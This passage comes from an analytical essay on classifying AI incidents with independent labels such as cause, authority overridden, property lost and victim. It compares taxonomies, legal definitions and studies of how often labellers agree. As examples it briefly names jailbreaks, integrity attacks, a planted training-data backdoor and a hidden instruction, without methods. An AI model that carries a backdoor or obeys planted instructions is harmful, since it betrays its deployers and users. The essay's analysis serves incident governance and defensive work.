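No value appears in all six rows, and the wrong dose and the planted backdoor share none. The weapon request and the provoked slur are started by the same kind of party and involve the same weakness, although one might kill people and the other might only offend them. An engineer could reasonably study them together, even though a company should treat the weapon request as far more urgent. The deleted database looks much like an attack except in the first column, which may be why security teams and safety researchers both claim such cases.

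The labels also show what each of the three disputed terms specifies.

| Term | What started it | Authority overridden | Property lost | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Anything | Anyone's or nobody's | Any or none | Someone, unless the output only breaks a policy |
| Jailbreak | A user, normally on purpose | The developer's or deploying company's | Integrity, if refusing is part of the model's function | Anyone or nobody |
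| Integrity attack | Someone, deliberately | Usually that of whoever controls the system | Integrity | Anyone or nobody |

Jailbreaks and integrity attacks both normally begin with a deliberate act, and both involve a loss of integrity if a safeguard counts as part of the system's function. Harmful outputs may have neither label, though a jailbreak or an integrity attack can cause them.

Bieringer and colleagues would exclude some of these cases. They consider an unethical use of AI "fundamentally different from an AI security incident" because there is no attacker. If they are right, the difference matters when choosing a defence, but an analyst can record it in the first column and keep both kinds of case in the same register.

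Separate labels also help when laws define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU AI Act's "serious incident", which depends mainly on the harm done, with California's "critical safety incident". California's definition includes unauthorised access to an advanced model's weights that results in death or injury, so it combines a cause with a harm. A company that labels both cause and harm in its records could search for either type of incident. If the wrong dose seriously injured a child, the incident would appear in a search for serious harm but not in one for unauthorised access to weights.

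### The cost of more labels

Five labels with six possible values each allow 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Nobody could learn that many classes or collect enough incidents to fill them.

Most combinations of labels never occur in practice. The eight viewpoints in the 2004 scheme allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues found only 31 likely ones. A cosmic ray that damages a chip, for instance, has no intent to record. An analyst also rarely needs all the labels at once. To learn whether users or third parties cause more privacy losses, she can compare just two columns.

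A label is worth adding only if someone would act differently because of the answer. Each new label takes time to fill in, and staff who are busy with an emergency may leave it blank or guess. It is still tempting to add more. Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, list 13 viewpoints, some with three values, which in theory allow 18,432 combinations.

A total of the "property lost" column would also still count the hidden instruction twice, because it has two values there. The company can prevent this by counting each incident number once, as it would with a mixed list.

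### When nobody knows the intent

Missing information is less of a problem for a set of labels than for a tree. If the first branch of a tree divides accidents from attacks, an analyst who doesn't know whether someone planted the false dose can't classify the event any further. With separate labels, she can write "unknown" for what started the event and still record the missing dose check and the danger to the child.

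But "unknown" should not also mean "neither". The MIT labels put unclear cases and cases that could go either way under "other", so a reader can't tell whether the evidence was lacking or showed that the case could go either way. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy of technical failures, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, marks each label as "known" or "potential". If Cisco did the same, its reviewers could record goal drift as "potential" until they had checked the training data for a backdoor.

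### Agreement between labellers

People can also disagree about several labels instead of one. Suppose that two analysts agree on each of five labels 90 per cent of the time, and that their disagreements are independent. They will agree on the whole record only

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent of the time. If they agree on each label 80 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 33 per cent. A disagreement over one label leaves the other four usable, however, whereas a wrong turn at the top of a tree can spoil every later choice.

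How closely labels agree depends on the task. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of an AI service into four causes, including infrastructure and model configuration. When they relabelled 31 of the 156 incidents, the two sets of labels agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). The engineers had a detailed rulebook and narrow categories, and they did not have to judge anyone's motives.

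Bieringer and colleagues tested a broader scheme on security incidents and report that different people consistently identified similar topics. This is weaker evidence of agreement than the engineers' 0.89, because people can identify similar topics without choosing identical labels. Bieringer and colleagues also report that a language model such as ChatGPT was of limited use for labelling incidents automatically.

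*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, tested agreement on a larger random sample of 150 incidents. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the system failed. This is some evidence that people agree more consistently on who suffered than on why, though incidents involving children may have unusually clear victims.

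*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement over harms but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. The MIT figures are also uncertain because usually only one person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels. A second group of coders might not find the same even split between intentional and unintentional risks.

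### Less use as a checklist

OWASP's ten risks would be more useful than independent labels to a tester who has an afternoon to examine a chatbot, even though the risks overlap. She needs a list of things to try, and she can't work out what to type from labels such as "integrity" and "third party". An instruction to test every combination of labels wouldn't help her either.

The values of a single label can still make a good checklist. Slattery and colleagues recommend going through their 24 subdomains during design reviews. They found that the published frameworks covered only eight of these on average, so someone relying on one framework could easily miss a subject. But a developer who uses only a list of harms could forget to check the training data, so developers also need a list of weaknesses or attack methods.

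An organisation could therefore use short lists to plan its tests and the full set of labels to record incidents. If it builds the lists from the same labels, staff can check whether the tests covered the weaknesses that caused those incidents.

### One taxonomy or several

Avižienis and colleagues call their eight viewpoints one taxonomy, while Slattery and colleagues call their two sets of labels two taxonomies. The structures are similar, and the difference is largely in naming. One document can contain several independent labels, but they have no single dividing principle, and people can use them without treating accidents and attacks as one kind of problem.

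Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies cause less trouble than several definitions. Conflicting legal definitions create conflicting duties that someone eventually has to reconcile. Taxonomies of cause and of harm address different questions, so a database can use both.

Giving every event every label matters more than keeping the labels in one manual. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, partly because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, none of these taxonomies covers the whole database. If one group labels the causes of some incidents and another labels the harms of others, nobody can use those labels to find out which causes lead to which harms. A hospital that fills in all five labels for both a dosing error and a planted backdoor can make that comparison, even if the labels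 are in separate manuals.
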